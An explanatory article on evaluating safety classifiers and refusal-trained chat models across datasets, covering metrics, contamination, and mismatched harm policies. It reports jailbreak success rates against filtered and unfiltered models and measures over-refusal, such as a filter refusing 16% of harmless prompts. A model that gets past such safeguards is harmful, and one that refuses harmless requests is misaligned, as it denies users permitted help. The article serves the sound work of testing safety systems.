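# Cross-dataset evaluation of refusal training and safety classifiers

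## What a cross-dataset safety test is

A cross-dataset safety test measures how well a safety system trained on one dataset of harmful and harmless text works on a dataset that other people built. Researchers run these tests on classifiers that flag unsafe text and on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The score a developer reports first often comes from an easier test on a random sample of the dataset used for training. Scores usually drop on a different dataset, often by 10 points or more. The drop is hard to interpret because the new dataset may contain harder text, a different proportion of harmful text, or text labeled by different rules.

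### Guard models and refusal training

A guard model is a classifier, now usually a fine-tuned language model, that labels a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, built an early one at Meta from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Its input has four parts: a numbered list of unsafe categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chat model's, the conversation, and the required output format. The first word of its output is "safe" or "unsafe", and if it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the probability of "unsafe" as the first word serves as a score between 0 and 1. The operator picks a threshold, and text that scores above it counts as unsafe.

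How to handle flagged text is a separate choice. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) replaced the chat model's response with a polite refusal whenever its guard model flagged the prompt or the response. It tested this on 2,000 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests disguised to get past a model's defences. The chat model Tulu 2 complied with 79.8% of them without the filter and 2.4% with it. Refusals of 250 harmless prompts in similar disguise rose from none to one (0.4%).

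In refusal training, developers fine-tune the chat model itself to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. In the same experiment, a version of Tulu 2 trained this way and run without a filter complied with 2.3% of the jailbreaks. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) call filters a system-level defence and refusal training a model-level one.

A refusal-trained model produces a reply rather than a label, so testers need a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether the reply is a refusal or harmful help. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test cases in which the model helps. Testers also need to report the refusal rate on harmless prompts, which a harm classifier can't measure because a correct answer and a needless refusal are both harmless text. Rao and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process and could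 get either a correct answer or a lecture about violence. If a refusal counts as flagging the prompt, the usual classification metrics also apply to refusal-trained models, but the results include the judge's mistakes.

### What a safety dataset contains

A safety dataset consists of items, a label for each item, and a harm policy, meaning the written rules that separate safe items from unsafe ones. Most policies come with a taxonomy, a list of harm categories such as violence, fraud or self-harm.

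The items are prompts or prompt-response pairs, and it matters which of these the label covers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had annotators judge each question and answer as a whole, so a question about how to make methamphetamine can be part of a safe pair if the answer neutralises the risk. Inan and colleagues had an in-house team label prompts and responses separately for 13,997 exchanges, and they counted about 48% of the prompts and 53% of the responses as unsafe. Testing a guard model on BeaverTails when it was trained only on prompt labels therefore tests it on a slightly different task from the one it learned.

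### The metrics

Take an invented test set of 1,000 prompts, 100 of them unsafe, and a guard model with these results:

| | Unsafe by the dataset's label | Safe by the dataset's label |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model flags it | 80 (true positives, TP) | 90 (false positives, FP) |
| Guard model lets it pass | 20 (false negatives, FN) | 810 (true negatives, TN) |

The metrics that recur in this literature all come out of those four cells:

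| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all items | 89% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2 | 85% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 47% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 59% |

Accuracy is a poor guide when unsafe items are rare. A program that flags nothing would score 90% on this set and beat the guard model, though its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its F1 zero. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low, but it doesn't show which. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested existing detectors on real chatbot prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool had a precision of 84.3% and a recall of 11.7%, while HateBERT, an older hate speech model, had a precision of 6.3% and a recall of 77.3%. Both had low F1 scores,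 20.6 for the moderation tool because of its low recall and 11.6 for HateBERT because of its low precision.

These metrics depend on the threshold. AUC does not, because it is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn unsafe item gets a higher score than a randomly drawn safe one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Some papers instead use AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, where random guessing gives roughly the share of unsafe items.

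### Why training and test data from one source flatter a classifier

Inan and colleagues randomly split their labelled data, using three quarters for training and one quarter for testing. All the prompts came from the same Anthropic collection, written by red-teamers, people who try to provoke a model into harmful output. One in-house team labelled everything under one policy. A classifier can do well on such a test by learning patterns specific to that collection and that team's labelling, even if it has learned little about harm in general.

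Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.945 on the held-out quarter of its own dataset, 0.847 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, and 0.626 on ToxicChat. OpenAI's tool also scored higher on OpenAI's dataset (0.856) than on Llama Guard's (0.764). The transfer gap is the score on held-out items from the source dataset minus the score on the target dataset. Part of Llama Guard's gap on ToxicChat comes from the metric, because AUPRC tends to be lower when unsafe prompts are rarer, and about half of Llama Guard's prompts are unsafe, compared with only 7% of ToxicChat's.

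The Tulu 2 results above deserve the same suspicion. The refusal-trained version learned from the training split of a jailbreak collection and was tested on its validation split. Many of WildGuard's training prompts also came from the method that produced those jailbreaks.

Detectors for hate speech and abuse on social media had trouble generalising to new datasets well before guard models existed. In 2021, Yin and Zubiaga reviewed the obstacles and possible solutions in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*. One obstacle was inconsistent definitions. Some researchers reserved "hate speech" for attacks on protected groups, while Google's Perspective API, a widely used comment-scoring service, defined toxicity as rudeness likely to drive people out of a discussion, and others used "toxic" to cover all of these. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*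 (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes these definitions as overlapping but not identical, which makes it harder to share datasets between projects. It also reports that models trained on public datasets did badly on OpenAI's production traffic, where texts were much longer than the tweets and Wikipedia comments typical of public data. When trained on about 90,000 public examples, the paper's classifier had an AUPRC of 0.063 for self-harm on that traffic. Adding synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled samples of the traffic raised it to 0.621.

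Lin and colleagues later ran a controlled version of the comparison, changing only the training data. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, separately on each of six older toxicity datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The best version, trained on abuse aimed at conversational systems, reached an F1 of 51.6. The version trained on Jigsaw's online comments got 28.4, and pooling all six datasets gave 42.7, worse than the best single dataset. Training on ToxicChat's own prompts gave 72.1, though some of that lead comes from training and testing on data from the same source.

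### Three ways two datasets can differ

Each item *x* has a label *y*, which is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) · P(*y* | *x*), where P(*x*) describes which texts appear and P(*y* | *x*) describes how they are labeled. The subscripts S and T mark the source dataset, on which the model was trained, and the target dataset, on which it is tested.

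**The inputs differ (P_S(*x*) ≠ P_T(*x*)).** Social media users mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, and a friendly request may contain toxic content. The training data of a model trained on posts includes few messages like these.

**The share of unsafe items, or prevalence, differs (P_S(*y*) ≠ P_T(*y*)).** Prevalence is 55% in BeaverTails and 7% in ToxicChat, and Markov and colleagues found 3.4% in a random sample of OpenAI's traffic. It changes some metrics even when the classifier behaves the same way. Suppose the guard model in the invented example keeps its 80% recall and 10% false positive rate but is tested on 500 unsafe and 500 safe prompts. Its precision rises from 47% to 89% and its F1 from 59% to 84%, while its accuracy falls to 85% and its balanced accuracy stays the same.

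**The labelling rule differs, so P_S(*y* | *x*) ≠ P_T(*y* | *x*).** Two teams would label the same text differently. Suppose a user says they intend to hurt themselves, and a chat model replies warmly but gives no link to professional help. Llama Guard's policy classes that reply as unsafe, however supportive it is. OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy covers text that depicts self-harm graphically or shows support for it, so the reply would not be flagged. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) lists the 25 categories of the gaming platform Roblox, which include spam, religious content and soliciting donations. On the paper's Roblox benchmark, Meta's Llama Guard 3 got an F1 of 3.5%. A guard model that applies its own policy perfectly still loses points on a target like this. The rule is a probability rather than a yes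 or no because annotators who share a policy still disagree.

Prevalence, P(*y* = 1), is determined by the other two quantities, since it is the sum over all *x* of P(*x*) · P(*y* = 1 | *x*). It has its own name because a dataset's builders can change it by collecting more unsafe items, and because precision, F1 and AUPRC depend strongly on it.

The distinction between definition mismatch and input shift matters most when interpreting a bad score. Definition mismatch is the part of the transfer gap that arises because the two datasets would label the same item differently. Input shift is the part that remains after someone relabels the target inputs under the source policy. More training on varied text may fix input shift, but it won't settle a disagreement about whether religious content is harmful.

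### The datasets that recur

Most cross-dataset tests of guard models use a fairly small set of datasets. Besides those already introduced, the set includes two called Aegis, from a group at the chipmaker Nvidia. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and Sreedhar, 2025) describes the second. WildGuardMix was built to train and test WildGuard, and its training and test parts differ enough to need separate table rows.

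| Dataset | Who wrote the inputs | Who labelled them | What the label covers | Size | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | Web authors (via the CommonCrawl archive) and language models | OpenAI, under its own taxonomy | Single texts | 1,680 texts | No figure in OpenAI's paper |
| ToxicChat | Users of a public demo of the Vicuna chatbot | Four researchers, after Perspective API had screened out prompts it scored as harmless | Prompts | 10,166 prompts | 7.1% |
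| BeaverTails | Red-teamers, largely Anthropic's (prompts); the model Alpaca-7B (answers, in the first release) | Over 70 crowdworkers | Prompt-response pairs | 333,963 labels on 99,734 distinct pairs | 55.4% |
| Aegis | Annotators, for an earlier Anthropic dataset | Human annotators | Human-model exchanges | 3,099 prompts in the training part, by Rao and colleagues' count | 64% of those prompts, by GPT-4's labels |
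| Aegis 2.0 | Earlier prompt collections; language models for responses | Human annotators, plus a jury of language models for responses | Prompts and responses | 34,248 samples | 48% of prompts and 38% of responses in the part Nandwana and colleagues used |
| WildGuardMix, training | Mostly language models, with some real users and annotators | Mostly GPT-4 | Prompts and responses | 86,759 items | 51% of prompts |
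| WildGuardMix, test | Language models | Three human annotators per item, by majority vote | Prompts and responses | 1,725 pairs | 44% of prompts |
| HarmBench | The benchmark's authors, guided by a summary of four AI companies' use policies | Nobody: every request is harmful by design | Requests for harmful behaviour | 510 behaviours, 110 of them with images | 100% |

Three smaller datasets serve more to probe for particular faults than to represent a wider range of prompts. SimpleSafetyTests contains blunt harmful requests about topics such as suicide, scams and child abuse. Do-Not-Answer contains requests that a model should refuse, and researchers use it to test the model's safeguards. XSTest has 450 prompts and tests for the opposite fault, exaggerated caution. Its categories include homonyms, figures of speech, and private facts about fictional characters.

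When every item in a test set is unsafe, false positives can't occur. Precision is always 100% and F1 depends only on recall, so a program that flags everything gets a perfect score. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, the stricter of two Aegis guard models scored 100 on SimpleSafetyTests. When Rao and colleagues used the same model as a filter for Tulu 2, the system refused 16% of the harmless prompts.

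## Choosing the datasets to train and test on

A transfer gap means little when the source and target datasets share material, and they often do. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets. Of the 59 released in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older datasets, compared with 10 of the 43 released in 2023. Of the 102 released in those two years, 21 were written entirely by language models, usually a version of GPT-3.5. Two datasets with different names and authors can therefore contain the same prompts, or prompts in the same machine-written style.

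### Recording each dataset's origin

For each candidate dataset, the tester records who wrote the prompts, which model generated any synthetic text, who or what assigned the labels, and what older data it was built from. The tester then drops every pair of training and test sets that shares an origin.

This can take some digging. WildGuardMix and Aegis have different authors and look independent. But Rao and colleagues added prompts from two Anthropic collections to WildGuardMix's training part, including the subsets that make up Aegis's training set. WildGuard's F1 of 89.4 on Aegis, its highest on any public prompt benchmark that mixes harmful and harmless items, is therefore weak evidence of transfer. Other pairs have similar links:

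| Trained on | Tested on | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix, training part | Aegis | Anthropic's prompts |
| WildGuardMix, training part | WildGuardMix, test part | The pipeline that generated the prompts |
| WildGuardMix, training part | OpenAI Moderation | OpenAI as labeller: its moderation tool labelled 1,888 of the training prompts |
| Llama Guard's training data | BeaverTails | Anthropic's red-team prompts |

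The link between WildGuardMix and OpenAI Moderation is weak because WildGuardMix's training set has 86,759 items. A tester could reasonably keep the pair and note the link.

A new benchmark may reuse items from older datasets, including items that a classifier was trained on. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) introduced GuardZoo, with 32,460 items. It took 9,219 of them from Aegis 2.0, 6,939 from WildGuardMix and 4,425 from BeaverTails, and relabelled them under one taxonomy. WildGuardMix's test part has only 1,725 prompt-response pairs, so some of those 6,939 items must come from the part that WildGuard was trained on.

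Applying the rule strictly can leave very little to test. *TRACE* (2026) lists HH-RLHF, one of the Anthropic collections in WildGuardMix, among the training data for three generations of Llama Guard and for Google's ShieldGemma. When too few unrelated pairs remain, the tester can keep the related ones but report them separately. Hu did this in *Safety-Flag* when comparing guard models with general models on six benchmarks. Two of the guards had been trained on data that overlapped a benchmark, so Hu reported those results separately.

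### The grid and its reference scores

The remaining datasets go into a grid, with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. Each cell holds the score of a model trained on its row's dataset and tested on its column's. Every cell uses the same base model, number of training items and metric, and the metric should be one that doesn't depend on prevalence, such as balanced accuracy or AUC. Adding a row where each model trains on every dataset except the one in its column gives a leave-one-dataset-out test, which a later section covers.

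A model's settings also need to stay the same across test datasets. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and the user decides whether controversial text counts as unsafe. Qwen (2025) reported an average F1 of 90.0 for the 8-billion-parameter version on seven English prompt benchmarks, using whichever setting scored better on each. Using either setting on all seven gives an average of about 86, below the 87.0 of a rival guard, PolyGuard.

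Each column also needs two reference scores. One comes from a model trained on the target dataset itself, which estimates how high a score on that dataset can go. The other comes from a general language model with no safety fine-tuning, prompted to do the task, and shows what an operator would get without training a guard model at all. In this invented example, the scores are balanced accuracy in per cent, so guessing gives 50:

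| Trained on | Test set X | Test set Y | Test set Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 84 | 70 | 77 |
| Dataset B | 80 | 66 | 79 |
| Dataset C | 78 | 68 | 74 |
| Reference: the target dataset itself | 95 | 72 | 88 |
| Reference: no training, general model prompted | 88 | 58 | 78 |

Judged against the two reference rows, the models transfer well to Y and badly to X, the reverse of what their raw scores suggest. Even a model trained on Y's own data reaches only 72, perhaps because Y's labels are noisy. The model trained on A comes within 2 points of that and beats the general model by 12. On X, all three trained models score below the general model. On Z, the best of them beats it by only one point.

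If the same datasets serve as both the rows and columns of the results table, the diagonal already shows how models score on the dataset they were trained on. Those scores partly measure how well a model can fit patterns specific to one dataset. *UniGuard* (2026) shows that the benefit of such training can be largely limited to the target dataset. It used PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether a model can spot breaches of written policies in records of AI agents' actions. Adding examples based on the benchmark's training part raised a small guard model's score on it from 64.78 to 70.26, but barely changed the model's scores on two other benchmarks.

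The prompted reference depends heavily on the choice of general model. In Hu's comparison, Gemma-2-9B was right on 83% of items, while Llama-3.1-8B was right on 54% and flagged 85% of the harmless ones. For two of the four models Hu retested, swapping the answer letters for "flag" and "do not flag" sometimes switched the model from over-flagging to under-flagging, or the reverse. It makes sense to use several general models and publish the exact prompt.

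Even a rough reference score helps show whether a drop between datasets is a failure to transfer. WildGuard's F1 is 89.4 on Aegis and 70.8 on ToxicChat. Rao and colleagues also prompted GPT-4 to do the task, and it scored 84.4 and 68.3. GPT-4's score falls by a similar amount, so most of the difference probably comes from the benchmarks, including ToxicChat's low prevalence of toxic content. A later section examines cases where general models beat specialised guards.

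### Test sets with only one kind of item

A test set measures only recall if every item is harmful, and only the false positive rate if every item is harmless. A classifier that flags nothing gets a perfect score on a set of harmless items, and F1 is useless there because there are no true positives to count.

In *Baszta*, Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026) used part of Gadzi Język, a set of 520 harmful Polish prompts, for testing. Nearly all the prompts in the set are labelled as crime, so a program that always answers "crime" gets a micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories, of 0.910 on the test part. Their own guard model scored 0.929, and Sójka, an established Polish one, scored 0.903, below the program. The difference was much clearer in macro F1, the plain average of the categories' F1 scores, where the program got 0.197 and their model 0.712. When they fitted thresholds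 on the set, their model flagged every safe text as crime.

Including single-class sets in an average can also change which classifier ranks higher. Two of the seven benchmarks in Qwen's average, SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, contain only harmful prompts. Over all seven, WildGuard averages 85.8 and Nvidia's NemoGuard 82.9. Without those two, NemoGuard leads by 81.3 to 80.4. It makes sense to leave single-class sets out of any average and report them in their own columns, as recall for harmful-only sets and as a false positive rate for harmless-only sets. Merging a harmful-only set with a harmless-only set from another source doesn't solve the problem, because a classifier could then score well by telling the two sources apart.

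### When the test set is already in the training data

The origin record should also cover the guard model's own training data, since public benchmarks are easy to download and tempting to train on. Górski and colleagues checked their training pool against six public benchmarks, ignoring differences in capitalisation and spacing. The pool contained 899 of the 900 items in PL-Guard, a carefully annotated Polish benchmark that would otherwise have been an ideal test. Its test split had been included as ordinary training data. Their model's F1 for detecting unsafe text on PL-Guard was 0.997, which they discarded as memorisation. They also removed 149 of 1,000 items from a second benchmark and 461 of 24,000 from a third.

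Exact matching misses paraphrases, translations and near-duplicates. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes direct contamination, where the training data contains the benchmark's items, from derivative contamination, where it contains only the benchmark's source material. In the derivative case, the test items may be newly written, so there is no matching text and only a record of where the datasets came from will show the link.

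Outsiders can't run either check on most other developers' guard models. Qwen trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million samples, built partly from seed prompts whose sources it doesn't name. Górski and colleagues could therefore confirm that their benchmarks were new to their own model, but had to assume this for Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3.

A detector's score may collapse on fresh data for reasons other than memorisation. In *GuardNet*'s comparison of detectors, protectai-v2 scored an F1 of 1.000 on a test set that overlaps public data and 0.000 on 200 items from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests and harmless counterparts. *GuardNet* (2026) attributes this to memorisation. But an F1 of zero means that the detector caught none of the harmful items, and its developers built it to detect prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions. A plain harmful request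 doesn't do that, so protectai-v2 may have been applying its own definition correctly.

### The November 2025 comparison of public and unseen prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the best-known result of this kind. Young tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the models overfitted to public benchmarks or were trained on them, but acknowledges that the data can't prove contamination.

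The two groups of prompts have very different class mixes. By Young's totals, the public group has 800 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, and the new group has 135 harmful and 10 harmless. (The counts listed for each source add up to 100 more harmless prompts than the totals.) Because nearly all the new prompts are harmful, accuracy on them is close to recall. A program that flags everything would be 62% accurate on the public prompts and 93% accurate on the new ones, so it would appear to generalise best.

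Young also gives each model's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts. That is enough to work out recall for each group, apart from a small uncertainty about the 10 harmless new prompts, which gives the ranges below:

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
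| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point loss of accuracy comes almost entirely from the difference in class mix, because it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both groups. Class mix also explains most of ShieldGemma's loss. The drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real, and much larger than the 8.2-point margin of error that Young gives for the new prompts.

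Granite-Guardian's 6.5-point drop is inside that margin, so its accuracy may not have fallen at all. It also had little room to fall, because its accuracy on the public prompts was already below that of the program that flags everything. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in each group. In Young's figures, it caught 49.9% of all harmful prompts and let 12.5% through. More than a third of its answers to harmful prompts are unaccounted for, probably because the parsing software couldn't read them as a verdict. I wouldn't choose a guard model because of that small gap.

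 None of this recommends it over Qwen3Guard.

Contamination is one possible cause of Qwen3Guard's fall, but the new prompts may also be harder. The public prompts mostly state their harmful purpose openly, while Young wrote the new ones around less obvious framings and acknowledges a possible bias towards styles expected to succeed. WildGuard also fell, by 45.6 points, and its training data are open, so anyone could search them for the public prompts. If few turned up, contamination couldn't explain WildGuard's fall and would be a less convincing explanation of Qwen3Guard's.

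The new labels may also follow a different definition of harm. Young's annotators agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but this only shows that they applied one standard consistently. Qwen's policy could class some of the same prompts as controversial. Young mentions safe and unsafe labels when describing the parsing rules, but not controversial ones, and how these are counted can change the results a lot. On a large set of Polish social media posts, Górski and colleagues raised the F1 of the smallest Qwen3Guard from 0.263 to 0.623 by counting controversial posts as flagged, but its false positive rate rose from 7.8% to 46.8%.

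Young's comparison has neither of the grid's reference scores. The easier one to add would be the score of a general model prompted to classify all 1,445 prompts. If its recall also fell by about 50 points, the new prompts would have to be harder or labelled by a different standard, unless the general model had seen the public prompts in training. Relabelling the 135 harmful prompts under Qwen's policy would then distinguish between these two explanations.

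## Comparing what two datasets call harmful

When the source and target datasets define harm differently, comparing their policies shows which kind of error a guard model will make. If the source policy covers something that the target policy leaves out, the guard produces false positives by flagging text labelled safe in the target dataset. If the target policy is broader, the guard misses text labelled unsafe there. Evaluators can find these differences with a definition audit, in which they read both policies and label some items under each. It is best to do the audit before running any model, because afterwards it is tempting to blame every bad score on definitions.

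### Collecting the written rules

The audit starts with the full annotation guidelines of both datasets, because categories with the same name can cover different content. *Lost in Localization* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces RabakBench, a safety benchmark for Singapore that has a hate category. Its labelling instructions limit hate to content about eight traits protected in Singapore. Sexuality isn't one of them, so an insult about someone's sexuality goes under "insults". Many other hate policies include sexual orientation, so a tester who matched categories by name would miss the difference.

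Annotation guidelines usually contain more than the published taxonomy. Markov and colleagues held regular sessions on ambiguous cases and kept adding examples and rules for borderline cases to their annotators' instructions, while the taxonomy in their paper is only an outline. Taxonomies also change between versions. The 2022 taxonomy has five top-level categories and none for illegal activity, while the OpenAI moderation tool that Chua and colleagues tested has 13 categories, including "illicit" and "self-harm/instructions". Anyone who audits OpenAI's 2022 dataset against the newer list will attribute to it categories that its annotators never used.

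Labels within a single dataset can also come from different sources. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) combined four moderation datasets and recorded how each row was labeled. Of the 255,992 rows it took from Aegis 2.0, humans labeled 43%, a jury of language models labeled 31%, and the rest were synthetic refusals. A written guideline may accurately describe only the labels that humans assigned.

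### Mapping the categories

Next, the tester takes each category in one policy and finds the matching category or categories in the other, if there are any. Chua and colleagues mapped the categories of the guard models and moderation services they tested to those of RabakBench. Amazon's "Insults" matches RabakBench's "Insults", while Llama Guard 4's "Violent Crimes" matches both physical violence and illegal misconduct. Llama Guard 4's categories for specialised advice (such as medical or legal), privacy, intellectual property and elections have no match, so Chua and colleagues left them out.

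The mapping has to run in both directions. In the same table, none of ShieldGemma's four categories matches RabakBench's self-harm or physical violence categories. ShieldGemma's average F1 across the benchmark's four languages was 31.65%, the third lowest of the 13 systems, probably partly because the benchmark tests it on harms that its policy doesn't name.

A comparison also has to include the lowest level of each taxonomy. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) compares other taxonomies with the benchmark's own, and its table has "None" for OpenAI's moderation tool under child sexual exploitation. But the tool's taxonomy, described by Markov and colleagues, has a subcategory for sexual content involving minors, which a comparison of top-level names misses.

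Two taxonomies can have similar broad categories but different specific ones. In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) wrote one taxonomy for training a guard model and another for testing it. Ten of the 12 broad classes in the test taxonomy have a loose counterpart in the training one, but none of the lowest-level categories match one to one. For example, the training taxonomy divides sexual content by how explicit it is, while the test taxonomy divides it by consent. They made the two differ on purpose, so this is an extreme case.

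A common reference taxonomy would save work, and the MLCommons taxonomy is the closest to one. *SalamahBench* (2026), an Arabic safety benchmark, adopted it but notes that many organisations still use their own definitions. Comparing two policies by mapping each to a third also adds a second round of mapping errors.

How much to trust the mapping depends on its use. Chua and colleagues warn that theirs is imprecise, and their main scores only measure whether a system flagged a text at all. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* abandoned mapping for its nine merged datasets because it introduced too much "mismatch and noise". Instead, three language models relabelled everything under a single taxonomy. They agreed on both the verdict and the categories for 20,133 items, and human annotators settled the rest. Such relabelling is too much work for most testers, but an imperfect mapping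 can still show them where to look more closely.

### What the label describes

Two policies with identical categories can still disagree if one classifies prompts by topic and the other by the user's intent. For example, the prompt "How do people launder money?" may be harmful under a topic-based policy but is probably acceptable under an intent-based one, since students and journalists ask the same question. A policy that classifies responses can't be applied until the chat model has answered, and under such a policy a general overview would be safe.

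For prompts, Qwen's policy aims to catch queries that "raise potentially harmful topics" as well as attempts to get unsafe responses. The 2022 OpenAI taxonomy classifies a text on its own, by what it depicts or supports. BeaverTails labels the question and answer together. The audit should record what each dataset labels and by what criteria, because a mismatch in either affects every category.

### Labelling a shared sample

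Reading can't settle every case, so the last step is to have the same annotators label one set of items under both policies. A random sample would mostly contain items that both policies call safe. Markov and colleagues had this problem when auditing their labels, because only 0.04% of the prompts they sampled from OpenAI's traffic involved self-harm. For each category, they therefore checked 10 texts that annotators had labelled undesired and 10 that their classifier scored above 50%.

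The same idea works for comparing policies. The tester draws items from each category on both sides, then adds some that a guard flags but the dataset calls safe. Annotators label everything under one policy and later under the other, without seeing the original labels. Suppose 200 items give these invented results:

| | Unsafe under the target policy | Safe under the target policy |
|---|---|---|
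| Unsafe under the source policy | 90 | 12 |
| Safe under the source policy | 48 | 50 |

The target policy is clearly stricter. A guard that applied the source policy without error would miss 48 items and wrongly flag 12. Some of those 60 disagreements will come from ordinary inconsistency between annotators, which the next section covers. The sample also has a much higher proportion of borderline items than the datasets do, so these counts show the direction of the mismatch but not its size. Measuring the size requires relabelling items from the test set itself, which a later section describes.

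### OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy against Qwen3Guard's

Qwen3Guard's policy has nine categories. Mapped onto the taxonomy behind the OpenAI Moderation dataset, they line up like this:

| OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy | Qwen3Guard's policy | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | OpenAI exempts medical and educational text; Qwen's definition has no exemption |
| Hateful content | Part of Unethical Acts | OpenAI exempts hate speech quoted for commentary |
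| Harassment | Part of Unethical Acts | Qwen also lists misinformation, extremism and offensive language |
| Violence | Violent, and part of Unethical Acts (threats) | OpenAI exempts neutral depictions; Qwen includes "depictions of violence" |
| Self-harm | Suicide & Self-Harm | OpenAI covers graphic descriptions; Qwen covers encouragement and methods |
| None | Non-violent Illegal Acts, Personally Identifiable Information, Politically Sensitive Topics, Copyright Violation, Jailbreak | Only Qwen covers these |

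Neither policy has a category for profanity or specialised advice, though Qwen's "offensive language" would probably cover some swearing. Some borderline prompts illustrate the differences between the policies. The bomb question is Qwen's example of an unsafe prompt, and the others are invented. The verdicts come from reading the definitions literally, not from running a model.

| Prompt | OpenAI's 2022 taxonomy | Qwen3Guard's policy |
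|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb" | Safe: it neither depicts nor supports violence | Unsafe: Violent |
| "Where can I download this year's bestsellers without paying?" | Safe | Unsafe: Copyright Violation |
| "Write a news story saying the government faked last week's flood" | Safe | Unsafe: Politically Sensitive Topics |
| "Describe the fighting on the first day of the Somme" | Safe: neutral depiction | Unclear: depictions count, but this is history |
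| "Fix the spelling in my diary", with a graphic account of self-harm | Unsafe: Self-harm | Unclear: no encouragement, but a harmful topic |
| "Write a joke about how everyone from that country is a liar" | Unsafe: Hateful content | Unsafe: Unethical Acts |

In every clear disagreement, Qwen's policy flags content that OpenAI Moderation labels safe, so a guard that follows Qwen's policy should produce false positives on that dataset. The number depends on the texts, which come from web pages and language models. If few of them ask for pirated books, Qwen's copyright category will cause almost no false positives. Its lack of exemptions for neutral descriptions of violence and for sex education may cause many more, because web pages contain plenty of both.

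### Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes

Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for borderline text, which strict mode counts as unsafe and loose mode counts as safe. Users can compare the two modes to see how much the borderline cases affect the results, without changing the model.

The policy defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Few items in the training data fitted that description, so Qwen built the label automatically. Its researchers had noticed that when they doubled the proportion of safe examples in a balanced training set, the model became more permissive and moved some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. They made use of this in four steps:

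1. They split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half they trained two models, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples. They chose the ratios by checking how permissive or conservative each model was on validation data.
3. Both models labelled the other half. Where their verdicts conflicted, the item became controversial.
4. They swapped the halves and repeated the process, so that every item got a label from models that hadn't trained on it.

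A further round used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to correct annotation errors. (The report contradicts itself about which model is which. It says that the strict one had the extra safe examples, though its own observation implies the reverse. This doesn't affect the label, which depends only on the two models disagreeing.)

In practice, then, "controversial" means that two versions of a classifier disagreed. Such items may be ones on which reasonable policies differ, but they may also be badly written, mislabelled or just hard. The F1 scores suggest that the label does pick up a good deal of real policy difference. These are for the 8-billion-parameter model on English prompts:

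| Test set | Strict | Loose | Loose minus strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 68.9 | 82.8 | +13.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 68.8 | 81.3 | +12.5 |
| Aegis | 91.4 | 76.0 | −15.4 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 86.1 | 82.5 | −3.6 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 99.5 | 97.4 | −2.1 |
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 98.5 | −1.5 |
| WildGuardMix, test part | 88.9 | 85.6 | −3.3 |
| Average | 86.2 | 86.3 | +0.1 |

Changing only how the guard treats borderline text, with the same weights, raises or lowers its score by 12 to 15 points on three datasets. In strict mode, it scores 22.5 points lower on ToxicChat than on Aegis, and a tester who ran only that mode might conclude that it can't cope with real users' prompts. In loose mode, it scores 6.8 points higher on ToxicChat than on Aegis.

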